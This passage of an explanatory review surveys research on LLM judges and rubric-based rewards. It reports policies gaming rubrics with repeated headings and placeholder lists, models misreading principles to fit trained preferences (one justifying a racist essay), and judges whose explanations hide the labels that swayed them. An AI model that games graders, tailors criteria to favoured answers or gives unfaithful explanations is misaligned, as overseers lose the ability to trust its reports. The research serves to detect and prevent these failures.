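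The policy in this experiment did not write the criteria, and the imbalance could have arisen without anyone slanting them. But a policy that wrote its own rubrics could produce the same imbalance by listing things its responses usually include and leaving out faults they usually have.

### Changing which criteria count

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also used two judges: GPT-4o-mini for training and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger check. On difficult medical questions outside the training set, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72 per cent.

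The size of the gap doesn't prove reward hacking, because one judge may be stricter than the other. But a constant difference in strictness cannot make one score fall while the other rises. The stronger judge's errors might still have changed as the answers changed, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers. They found that answers from late in training contained many repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content.

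Their remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step. All attempts at the same request are scored with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is left out. Leaving out between 30 and 50 per cent of the criteria generally worked best. Over the later part of training, the best settings raised the average score given by the stronger judge by up to 3 percentage points on the medical questions and 7 on the science questions.

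Leaving out half the criteria hardly changed the peak scores, so its main benefit was to slow the later decline. The largest model's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. A developer who could regularly check scores with the stronger judge might do nearly as well by stopping training at the peak.

Randomly leaving out criteria works less well when some of them are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same behaviour and each is independently left out 50 per cent of the time, the reward for that behaviour disappears only 25 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by leaving out similar criteria together. They also tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which the model's attempts differ most, but it did worse than using the rubric unchanged.

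Dropout would probably do little about trivial criteria that a policy wrote for itself, because an answer that meets ten easy criteria also meets any five of them. It helps only if some of the criteria reward answers that are actually better.

A developer could instead repair the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) does this before training, while MetaRubric revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's answers. Fan and Yoon warn that such revisions could move the rubric towards what the policy already does, so they allow changes to a criterion's wording but not to its requirements. For example, "considers the patient's location" can become "asks for the patient's location" if that is what the criterion meant.

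MetaRubric also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often, within limits that keep essential criteria above optional ones. A policy that set the weights to raise its own score would do the opposite. The full method improved accuracy on a medical test by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary rubric training, but it also changed how the judge awarded credit, so the gain can't be attributed to the safeguards on revision alone.

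Even natural-looking edits to a rubric can shift a judge's preferences. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that such edits cut accuracy in the affected domain by up to 27.9 per cent, and that models trained on the judge's verdicts inherited the bias.

### When the model is its own critic

In self-critique, a model also judges its own answers. An influential early example is *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. People wrote a set of principles, and a model used them to criticise and revise its answers. A model also compared answers to produce the preference labels for reinforcement learning. These labels replaced human judgements of harmlessness, but the starting model had already learned to be helpful from human feedback. In human evaluations of harmlessness, the resulting model did as well as or better than models trained on human labels.

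The model in that method had to interpret the principles but did not choose them. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had more freedom. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), K2 compared pairs of its own answers on tasks without a checkable result, such as creative writing. It used general rubrics on qualities such as clarity, along with rules meant to prevent reward hacking and criteria that people wrote for particular kinds of request.

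Moonshot made some of these criteria mandatory but gave K2 "the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors". Although people wrote the criteria, K2 helped to set their weights, which can be enough to decide the winner.

During training, Moonshot kept updating this critic with results from tasks such as mathematics, where programs could check whether K2's answers were right. The report presents this as a way for the critic's standards to change along with the policy. That is useful if the policy improves, but the critic might also come to share the policy's faults.

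The checks probably help the critic recognise errors of fact and reasoning. It is less clear that they can teach it how to weigh caution against clarity, since a correct proof doesn't settle that. The K2 report acknowledges that the model may sometimes overstate its certainty, because the rules penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and the general rubrics reward clear, decisive answers. People wrote those rules, so this is a flaw in the design and not a sign that K2 favoured itself.

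K2 is a well-documented example, but Moonshot has since released *Kimi K2.5* (2026) and Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) describes as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

*AudioRSI* (2026) applies self-critique to models that reason about sound. The policy makes K attempts, and a copy of it compares them in pairs. Each attempt gets 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and its self-critique score is the average of these points. The full reward is

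R_total = R_outcome + α R_self-critique

where R_outcome depends on an outside check of the answer and α sets the influence of the critic. The self-critique score mainly separates attempts that the outside check treats as equal. If a correct answer earned one point more than a wrong one, and α were below 1, the critic could never put a wrong answer ahead of a correct one.

Comparing answers in pairs also removes the simplest reason to lower the standard, because if the critic judges each pair consistently, the average self-critique score is always 0.5, however lenient the critic is. A criterion that every answer meets only produces ties. But the critic can still favour a particular answer by choosing a criterion that suits it.

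AudioRSI updates the critic's copy only from time to time, so the standard does not change every time the policy does. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) rewards a model's critique of its own work only if the model's verdict on its final answer matches an outside check, so praising a wrong answer earns no critique reward. As with the self-evolving rubrics, though, this protection depends on knowing the correct answer.

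### Bending principles to fit a trained choice

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied what a model does when it is given criteria that oppose a choice it learned to favour in training. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, to make a particular kind of choice, such as taking a smaller payoff now over a larger one later. They then gave it a "constitution", a list of principles in the prompt, that called for the opposite choice.

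Two of the five conflicts concerned immediate and delayed payoffs, two concerned safe and risky options, and one concerned harmful requests. Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the constitution less and less. In their chains of thought, they increasingly misread or downplayed its principles.

One model, trained to prefer immediate payoffs, had to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit. It misinterpreted a principle about being helpful and dismissed another about creating value, suggesting that the larger payoff might not be needed in a year. Another model justified writing a racist essay by claiming the essay would make people angry, raise awareness and so help to combat racism.

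These models did not choose their principles, so what they did is not quite the same as writing a convenient rubric. Playing down a principle has much the same effect as reducing its weight, but misreading one is closer to misapplying a fair criterion. Howe and Carroll counted both as motivated reasoning, so their figures don't show how often each occurred.

Training did not directly reward these reinterpretations. The researchers introduced the constitution only when they tested the models, and the earlier reward depended only on the model's choice, apart from a formatting penalty. Learning to favour an outcome was apparently enough to change how the models interpreted standards they had not seen in training. A model may therefore reinterpret criteria to favour an outcome even if it was never rewarded for doing so.

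Howe and Carroll used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to score how motivated the reasoning was on a scale of 1 to 5. As a check, one of the researchers rated 50 examples, and 46 of those ratings were within a point of the model's. Small models that monitor such reasoning can be swayed by it and approve choices they would otherwise have flagged.

The main prompts may have made the effect look stronger. In the four settings about payoffs and risk, the researchers asked the model which answer it thought was right before it went through the principles, which invited it to defend that answer. When they only told it to follow the constitution, it complied more often, but in most settings compliance still fell over training. They also used only one small model, trained it on fewer than 240 examples per setting, and ran each experiment once. All the training examples pushed against the later constitution,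 and a commercial model's training is likely to be much less extreme.

The effect appeared both in models trained to prefer safe options and in models trained to prefer risky ones, so it was not limited to harmful behaviour. But each model received a constitution opposed to its training, so the principles changed along with the preference. A cleaner test would give both models the same principles and ask how much each principle should count.

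## How can biased choice of criteria be detected?

A single rubric seldom shows that its author chose the criteria to suit a verdict. In the running example of an accurate answer A and a clear answer B, an auditor could find a rubric reasonable whether it gives accuracy 60 per cent of the weight or 30. A hundred rubrics by the same judge are more informative. If accuracy gets 60 per cent whenever the judge prefers the more accurate answer, and 30 per cent whenever the judge prefers the less accurate one, then the weights depend on the judge's preference.

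Explanations have the same limitation. A judge that cites clarity in one case and accuracy in the next may have good reasons both times.

### Before and after the verdict

The most direct test compares the criteria a model picks with and without knowing which answer won. An experimenter gives the model a question and a list of possible criteria, and asks which ones are essential. In a separate conversation, the experimenter asks again but includes two answers and names the winner. A marker who doesn't know the result records which criteria the winning answer meets, so the experimenter can check whether the model picks those criteria more often when it knows the winner.

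| Share of criteria the model rates essential | Winner meets the criterion | Winner fails it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it learns the verdict | 55% | 53% | 2 points |
| After it learns the verdict | 70% | 45% | 25 points |

A gap can be innocent, because an answer may have won by meeting the criteria that matter. The earlier ratings show how much of the gap was there already. The excess is

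D = (70 − 45) − (55 − 53) = 23 percentage points

Of these, 15 points come from criteria that the winner meets, which the model called essential more often once it knew the result. The other 8 come from criteria that the winner fails, which it called essential less often.

If the ratings are independent, the standard error of D is

SE = √[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.53 × 0.47) / 200] ≈ 0.069

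or about 7 points. The excess is 3.3 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in a thousand tests. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 37 points, so the size of the shift remains uncertain.

Independence is a strong assumption, since ratings of different criteria for the same pair of answers tend to be similar. The test therefore needs many pairs of answers as well as many criteria. Suppose the 200 ratings in each cell came from only 20 pairs, with ten criteria each and a correlation of 0.3 between ratings of the same pair. The standard error would nearly double, to about 13 points, and the excess would no longer be statistically significant.

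The test also needs the separate marker to decide which criteria the winner meets. If the model decided this itself, it might credit the winner too generously on the criteria it had called essential. That would be misapplying the criteria, but in the table it would look the same as a biased choice of them.

A model could also produce this result by honestly revising its criteria after seeing the answers. *RubricCraft* (2026) discusses a form of such revision called "criteria drift", which an earlier project, EvalGen, observed among its users. Grading answers led them to change their criteria, and some criteria made sense only in relation to the answers they had seen. To rule out this explanation, the experimenter can show both answers in both conversations, so that only the verdict differs.

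The verdict may also inform the model's choice of criteria, because a model told that experts chose A can reasonably infer that A's strengths matter to experts. To rule this out, the experimenter could pick the winner by coin toss and tell the model so. If the model still rated the winner's strengths as more essential, this inference could not explain why. If it did not, the result would be weaker evidence, because a coin toss may not give the model any preference to act on.

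Finally, the test measures the criteria a model states, which may not be the ones it uses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* describes an experiment in which Mistral-7B reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations, while the answers stayed the same. A judge that followed the criteria should have reversed its verdict every time. The judge tested did so in only 16.8 per cent of pairs with answers from Gemma and 32.2 per cent of those with answers from Llama. A judge this insensitive to criteria could tailor its rubric thoroughly without changing the result, or give a biased verdict under a sound rubric. It is therefore worth having an independent judge apply both the earlier and the later rubric to see whether the winner changes.

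### Swapping the favourite

In a swap test, the model reads the same two answers twice and is told once that it wrote A and once that it wrote B. If it gives accuracy more weight when told that it wrote A, the content of the answers cannot explain the difference.

The swapped fact should be irrelevant to the criteria, but it may be relevant to the scores. If A is labelled as an expert's work, a judge might reasonably trust its factual claims more and score it higher for accuracy. But expert authorship is no reason to think that accuracy matters more for this question. A swap test that records the weights is therefore easier to interpret than one that records only the verdict. The two-role upgrade test and the reversed questions described earlier mainly measured verdicts.

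The weights a model gives its criteria also vary from one attempt to the next, so some will shift towards its preferred answer by chance. The experimenter should also count shifts away from that answer, and should vary the order of the answers in case the model prefers whichever comes first.

### Applying new criteria to old cases

A judge that revises its criteria can apply the new ones to cases it has already decided. Suppose a judge has ranked 40 pairs of answers, giving accuracy 60 per cent of the weight. It then encounters a pair in which its own model family's answer is clear but inaccurate, and lowers the weight on accuracy to 30 per cent. Under the new weight, 12 of the 40 earlier results would reverse, six in favour of its own family and six against.

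A judge that has learned something about the task should accept all 12 reversals, or make exceptions for reasons unrelated to who wrote the answer. If it accepts all six that help its family and only one of the six that hurt it, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a judge that accepted seven of the 12 at random would produce that pattern less than one time in a hundred.

Language models usually begin a conversation with no record of earlier ones, so the experimenter has to supply the old cases along with the new rubric. The test is also easy to pass if reversed verdicts will never take effect, because the judge then loses nothing by being consistent about old cases.

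### Comparing the rubric with other defensible ones

Pan and colleagues require a winning answer to win under every weighting the rubric allows. They test this separately from agreement with people, because a judge's verdicts may match people's even when its rubric leaves the winner open. For example, a rubric might let accuracy count for 30 to 70 per cent of the score, with answer A beating answer B over about two-thirds of that range and losing over the rest. Neither answer meets the requirement, so whoever sets the exact weight decides which one wins.

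An experimenter could test whether a judge used that freedom to help its favourite by collecting 19 other rubrics from people and models that have not seen the answers, then ranking all 20 by how much they help the favourite. If the judge chose impartially from the same range, its rubric should be equally likely to land at any rank. An impartially chosen rubric would still be the most helpful in one case out of 20, so a single case proves little. Over 40 cases, however, its average position should be close to the 50th percentile, with a standard error of about 5 points. An average at the 75th would be more than five standard errors too high.

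Such a result could still reflect a fixed preference for certain criteria, such as always giving accuracy a lot of weight, so the experimenter should also change which conclusion the model prefers.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses a small version of this comparison to measure how reliable individual verdicts are. Five judges each assess every pair of answers under three rubrics and in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per pair. The judges are told simply to pick the better answer under one rubric, to treat any material error as grounds for rejection under another, and to check the evidence first under the third. Because the researchers wrote all three rubrics, the design can show how much a verdict depends on the rubric but not which rubric a judge would have picked.

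### What labels do to a judge's verdict

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ran an unusually full set of label tests on judges' verdicts and explanations. They call a judge cue-invariant if its ranking and explanation both stay the same when irrelevant labels change but the texts don't. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. The labels attributed summaries to either a large language model or an older program that extracts sentences from the source.

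Language models write better summaries than those programs, and the judges chose the models' summaries at least 970 times in 1,000. For most experiments, Tapwal and colleagues therefore had one language model write both summaries, as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The judges saw the pairs under five conditions.

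| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | Summary 1 labelled as the language model's, summary 2 as the older program's |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | Credible-looking badges that carry no information |
| Reveal-After | The swapped labels, then the Truth labels after the first verdict |

Because one model wrote both summaries, even the Truth labels were wrong about summary 2 in most of the experiments.

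The researchers also compared three ways of judging. In the baseline, the judge gave a verdict with a short explanation. In structured chain of thought, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third procedure, Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary for each of the four criteria, quoting the passages that support them, and gives no verdict.
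2. The notes are now locked, and the judge uses them alone to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. The scores are added with equal weights to give the ranking, and the judge justifies it by reference to the notes.

To measure the effect of labels on verdicts, Tapwal and colleagues calculated

anchoring = L / (L + O + T)

where L, O and T are the increases since the Blind condition in the share of verdicts for the summary that the label favours, for the other summary and for a tie. A decrease counts as zero. A value of 1 means that all the movement went towards the label's favourite, even if the movement was tiny, so they also reported L by itself. Other measures covered how often a judge recognised a tie when blind, how often it changed its verdict after the reveal, and how far its explanation changed when its verdict did not.

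The next table shows how many of 1,000 verdicts went to summary 1, first without labels and then with the Truth labels.

| Judge | Baseline | Structured chain of thought | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 → 1,000 | 97 → 680 | 34 → 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 → 860 | 110 → 660 | 37 → 42 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 → 1,000 | 206 → 920 | 93 → 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 → 750 | 168 → 867 | 58 → 68 |
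| Zephyr-7B | 510 → 1,000 | 142 → 805 | 50 → 51 |

The baseline judges never called a tie, although the prompt allowed it, and three of the five chose the summary with the language-model label every time. Judges that thought through the criteria first could recognise 71 to 84 per cent of pairs as ties without labels, but they stopped calling most of those pairs ties once they saw the labels. Proof-Before-Preference judges called 82 to 94 per cent of pairs ties without labels, and their verdicts hardly changed when they saw them.

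The Flip condition, which swaps the labels, should show whether judges were following the label itself, but its results are confusing. In the main text, baseline judges barely move towards the summary that the swapped labels favour, but an appendix describes the same condition as strong anchoring. In the appendix's counts, summary 1 won at least 750 times in 1,000 under the baseline, whichever way round the labels were. If judges had preferred whichever summary carried the language-model label, summary 2 should have won after the swap. Placebo badges also pushed four of the five baseline judges towards summary 1, so perhaps any label had that effect.

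After the reveal, baseline judges changed 76 to 85 per cent of their verdicts and structured judges 76 to 82 per cent, compared with 5 to 22 per cent under Proof-Before-Preference. The experiment had no control in which judges reconsidered without a new label, so some of the changes may have come from the request to think again.

Explanations changed a good deal even when the verdict stayed the same, with an average difference between 0.75 and 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical. This is weak evidence of rationalization, because changing a prompt can reword an answer for many reasons. A more specific measure was how often the explanation's language resembled a description of the label's favourite. This happened in about 43 per cent of Mistral's explanations, 25 to 35 per cent of Llama's, and at most 10 per cent of the other judges'.

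Tapwal and colleagues also padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone. Structured judges shifted the most, by 8 to 14 percentage points towards the altered summary, compared with 4 to 11 for the baseline and at most 2 for Proof-Before-Preference. Naming the criteria may have given judges more ways to justify preferring the longer or more confident text. But structured judges also called more ties before the changes, so more of their verdicts could easily shift.

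Proof-Before-Preference's stability also comes largely from ties. A judge that called every pair a tie would never be swayed by cues, but it would be useless. The two people who checked said a tie was usually the right answer, but the results don't show that the procedure can still pick the better summary when there is one. The scoring scheme itself will also produce many ties, because it gives equal weight to four criteria, each scored from 0 to 5. The labels stayed visible while the judge wrote its notes, so the stability did not come from hiding them.

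The study covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals. More importantly for this question, the researchers fixed the criteria in the structured procedures and the weights in Proof-Before-Preference. The experiment therefore tests whether labels change the judge's verdicts and explanations, not whether they change its standards. Requiring the judge to also propose its own weights under each set of labels would test this.

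### Explanations that leave out the cue

This bias would be easy to detect if a judge model's explanation included what had influenced its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether explanations do this, using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers added a sentence about each text's source or date, then swapped the sentences and changed nothing else.

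GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72 per cent of the time when labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, but 42 per cent of the time when the dates were swapped. Gemini chose the first of two stories 83 per cent of the time when labels attributed it to a human and the second to a language model, but 61 per cent of the time when those labels were swapped. The explanations cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, and none mentioned a label.

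Some of the other effects were only 3 to 7 points, which could be due to chance with 100 pairs. The date of a factual answer is also somewhat relevant, since an explanation from 1950 might be outdated. That justification is weaker for stories, where the same swap changed GPT-4o's results by 16 points.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. It has the same lead author as the earlier study, so it is not an independent replication. The table gives its results for dates. A shift is the change in how often the judge chose the first text when the labels were swapped.

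| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Explanations that mention the date | Stories: shift | Explanations that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted its judgments by 71 points on stories and never mentioned the date. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date on factual questions, but their judgments shifted about as much as those of judges that did not, so mentioning it did not protect against the bias.

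Some explanations also mentioned labels that had no apparent effect. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 per cent of its explanations of factual verdicts, yet its choices shifted by only 3 points. Gender labels had small and inconsistent effects, and no judge mentioned them. An auditor who searched the explanations for suspicious words would have flagged Qwen for ethnic bias, although ethnicity barely affected its choices, and missed GPT-4o's preference for recent dates.

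The judge may have left the date out of its explanations partly because of its instructions, which were to give a brief reason why the chosen text was better and, for factual questions, to consider correctness and clarity. This does not make the explanations more useful for detecting bias.

Neither study checked whether the stated reasons changed with the labels. If a judge praised completeness when the longer answer had the favoured label and clarity when the shorter one did, the explanations would contain evidence of tailored criteria even though none mentioned the label. Researchers could look for this pattern by grouping the stated reasons by which text had the favoured label.

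### Predicting rationalization from inside the model

If a model's words are unreliable, its internal activity may be more useful. In the hint experiment described earlier, Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes, small programs that predict something from a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). They used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a tag in the data.

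They labelled the training examples by comparing each answer with the one the model gave without a hint. A response counted as motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, aligned if it would have chosen that option anyway, and resistant if it kept a different answer. They excluded responses in which the reasoning mentioned an expert's hint or a tag.

The probes could predict motivated responses before the model had written any reasoning. Their AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen motivated case higher than a randomly chosen other case, was between 65 and 82 per cent, where guessing would give 50. On the narrower task of separating motivated from aligned answers, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small model that read the whole chain of thought. Probes applied to the activations after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, though only slightly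 for Llama.

Another probe predicted which option the hint had pointed to. In Qwen's middle layers, on one set of questions, it was 99 per cent accurate at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell almost to chance partway through, then rose to 95 per cent near the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it approaches its answer, even when the written reasoning never mentions the hint.

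A probe with an AUC in this range is useful for research but is weak evidence that any particular response is motivated. Suppose 10 per cent of responses are motivated, and a probe flags 70 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the rest, which corresponds to an AUC of about 77 per cent. Out of 1,000 responses, it would flag 70 motivated ones and 270 others, so nearly four in five flags would be wrong.

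Early prediction also doesn't prove that the model had already settled on its answer. A model that is unsure is probably easier to sway, so a probe might detect uncertainty rather than a decision. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't know which features their probes rely on or whether those features cause the behaviour. They also don't know whether the method works beyond multiple-choice questions with planted hints. Outsiders cannot use it on models whose developers keep the activations private.

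The probes also depend on comparing cases, because their training labels came from asking each question with and without a hint. They predict changes in a model's answer rather than in its criteria. To detect tailored rubrics, researchers would need to train a probe on examples in which a model wrote different criteria when told that a different answer had won.

A simpler measure can show what a model favours before it reasons. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, recorded the probability pᵢ that a model gave to each of n options when it had to answer immediately. They measured how undecided it was by the normalised entropy,

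H = −(1 / log n) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is 1 when all options are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. With two options, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.47, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.97.

When Mistral-7B was more certain of its answer at the start, its reasoning tended to be shorter, with more support for that answer and less argument against the alternatives. The reasoning was also more likely to end up supporting the original answer. Wan and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. But the reasoning could also be shorter because easy questions need less discussion, and the correlations come from averages over groups of questions, which usually makes them look stronger than they are for individual questions.

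They also gave models reasoning that another model had written to support a different answer. On one set of common-sense questions, OLMo2-7B accepted the conclusion of Mistral's reasoning 78 per cent of the time when its initial preference was weak and 50 per cent when it was strong. An experimenter studying rubrics could use the same probabilities to find out which answer a model favours before asking it for criteria. The human bias index lacked this step.

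### Auditing a rubric as a measuring instrument

A rubric that fails these tests may simply be bad, so an auditor also needs to check its ordinary quality. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, treat a rubric as part of a measuring instrument. The same judge with a different rubric is a different instrument, so they test the two together in four ways:

- **Structure:** whether each criterion covers one thing, is consistent and has a clear scope.
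- **Reliability:** whether different judges, repeated runs and paraphrases of the rubric give similar results.
- **Preference fit:** whether the rubric helps a judge predict which answer people preferred.
- **Robustness:** whether an answer can score highly on a criterion while defeating its purpose.

In the last test, one model writes answers designed to exploit a criterion. A second model scores them, and a third, which doesn't see the scores, decides whether each high-scoring answer violates the criterion's purpose. The Verified Fool Rate is the share of all the answers that score highly and are judged to violate that purpose. People who checked the third model's decisions agreed with 72.7 per cent of the violations it had reported, so the rate is approximate.

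Roy and colleagues compared six sources of rubrics, and none was best on every test. Agreement between judges was a particularly poor guide to robustness. Two sources had similar agreement (0.56 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect) but fool rates of 51.7 and 33.0 per cent. The source with the lowest agreement, 0.32, also had the lowest fool rate, 29.7 per cent. Several judges may misunderstand a criterion in the same way, so an auditor should not treat their agreement as proof that the rubric is sound.

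The audit also suggests repairs. PReMISE's rubrics initially included criteria such as length, which distinguished many pairs of answers but did not consistently favour the one people preferred. Keeping only criteria that usually favoured the preferred answer raised the judges' average accuracy from 65.0 to 68.6 per cent. Separately, rewriting criteria to close loopholes cut the fool rate from 46.4 to 36.0 per cent and barely reduced agreement between judges, from 0.531 to 0.519.

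A tailored rubric could pass all four tests. It might be clear, easy to apply consistently and hard to exploit, and it would fit the recorded preferences especially well if its author had chosen the criteria to match them.

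## Does fixing the criteria in advance solve the problem?

Detecting tailored criteria takes many cases and careful comparison, so it would be better to prevent the tailoring. A judge that fixes its criteria before seeing the answers cannot tailor them to a particular answer. Fixing criteria in advance reduced bias in the two experiments on people described earlier. Medical researchers have tried it on thousands of clinical trials, but many changed their criteria after publishing them.

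### Trials that changed their outcomes

A drug trial may measure many outcomes, such as pain, sleep and blood pressure. Even if the drug does nothing, researchers who test enough outcomes may find a significant result by chance, as the AI agents did with the employment programme, and present it as the one they were looking for. Preregistration is meant to prevent this practice, called outcome switching. Before they begin the study or look at the data, researchers publish a time-stamped plan that names a primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment worked. Two public registries opened in 2000, and in 2005 an international committee of medical editors made advance registration a condition of publication.

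The largest set of audit figures is in *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), which combined 89 articles comparing plans with published results. An estimated 29 to 37 per cent of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome, and 50 to 75 per cent in a secondary outcome. In one example, a team registered the severity of complications as the primary outcome for a trial of an ultrasound treatment for tremor, but the published article used improvement in tremor instead.

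Individual audits vary a good deal in how often they find changed outcomes. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found a change in 130 of 389 trials that had clearly registered an outcome in advance. About half of the 130 had left out a registered outcome or no longer labelled it as primary, and 40 had introduced a new one. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found changes in 76 of 285 trials on digestive and liver diseases, most often to when researchers measured the outcome. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found differences in 45 of 102 comparisons among early studies of COVID-19, and the studies' researchers had justified none of them.

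These figures don't show how many of the changes were meant to make a treatment look better. Most of the articles in the 2023 review did not record whether researchers had disclosed their changes, and a disclosed change does little harm. The reviewers, for example, amended their own registered plan and listed the amendments.

Registration does little if nobody compares the plan with the result. Only one of the 89 articles described an attempt to correct the discrepancies, by writing to journal editors about 58 trials. In a later experiment, sending peer reviewers the registered plan did not reduce discrepancies. Some plans also commit researchers to very little. In the COVID-19 audit, registry entries specified both a method and a time of measurement for only 44 per cent of primary outcomes. Other plans are registered too late. In the *Comparison* audit, researchers had registered 92 of the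 559 trials after the trials finished.

Developers can enforce precommitment more easily than journals can, because they can write a program that scores answers only under the registered rubric. *RubricCraft*, a system for building and repairing rubrics, stores each accepted rubric with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. But nobody appears to have tested whether fixing the criteria first reduces models' bias towards the answers they already prefer.

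### People who needed to see the answers

The main objection to fixing criteria in advance is that people often cannot say what they want until they have seen some answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied this with EvalGen, a tool for checking a model's outputs. A model suggests criteria, which the user can edit. The user marks some outputs good or bad, and EvalGen selects the automatic checks that best match those marks. Nine professional developers tried it, most of them on a program that picked out named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets.

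Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two had required every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing the outputs they wanted to require only that most were. Another hadn't considered whether the program could turn "#Nike" into "Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this developer said. Shankar and colleagues concluded from this criteria drift that people cannot settle their criteria completely before they judge outputs.

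The study cannot establish that in general, because it involved only nine people working for about an hour, mostly on one task. The examples are also ambiguous. The two developers who relaxed the rule on proper nouns may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have lowered it to match what the program could do. Shankar and colleagues describe these changes as fitting the criteria to the model's behaviour. The study could not show whether the developers would have relaxed the rule for a competitor, because it had no rival program to compare.

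Later work confirms the drift and raises the same doubt about it. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked ten experts (dietitians and mathematics teachers), ten lay users and five language models to write criteria for answers to questions about diet or algebra. Each wrote criteria from the question alone, and all three groups revised or added to them after reading three answers. The people often made changes in response to faults in the answers. For example, one dietitian added a rule against carb cycling after reading an answer that recommended it.

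The models mostly turned what they had read into criteria. One criterion required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted answers to avoid that term. Another required the next steps in solving an equation, while a teacher wanted a hint that stopped after the first step. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are real drift or overfitting, in which criteria fit the answers already read too closely to be useful for judging others. The models date from 2024 and had only brief instructions, and the study did not test whether anyone's criteria led to better verdicts. Still, a model that treats whatever it has just read as a requirement could favour an answer without having preferred it beforehand.

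Other evidence indicates that people's priorities can be fairly stable. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, usually a few weeks apart. The two ratings agreed only moderately, but the relative importance of criteria such as originality and clarity did not change detectably. The researchers used a fixed list of eight criteria and could not add any. This result suggests that people can keep to a set of weights more easily than they can write a complete list.

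Seeing answers can improve the criteria. *RubricCraft* compares rubrics for spreadsheet tasks, where a program can check the cells. Rubrics written from the task and the original spreadsheet passed 42.6 per cent of wrong outputs, compared with 29.5 per cent for rubrics built with the full system, whose inputs included attempted answers. Not all of that gain came from the attempted answers, because the system was also given more detailed instructions and the changes made in the correct spreadsheet.

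In a separate test, the system revised rubrics after comparing attempts by three models. In an audit of 19 revisions, 11 were judged to be improvements and four to be harmful. Sometimes the revised rubric allowed a mistake that all three models had made.

### How to revise without favouring an answer

Criteria sometimes have to change, and the aim is to change them without knowing which competitor will benefit. The simplest way is to revise the rubric using answers from outside the competition.

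*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revises a rubric using answers written to expose its gaps. A model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault, such as correctly naming Paris as the capital of France but placing it in Asia. If a separate check confirms the fault, the model revises the rubric in another call. The revision is kept only if the faulty answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are preserved. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

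This raised the rubrics' average accuracy in choosing the better of two answers from 70.1 to 77.1 per cent, without using any of the answers in the test. But the same model wrote, attacked and reviewed the rubrics, so a fault it does not recognise would probably remain after every round.

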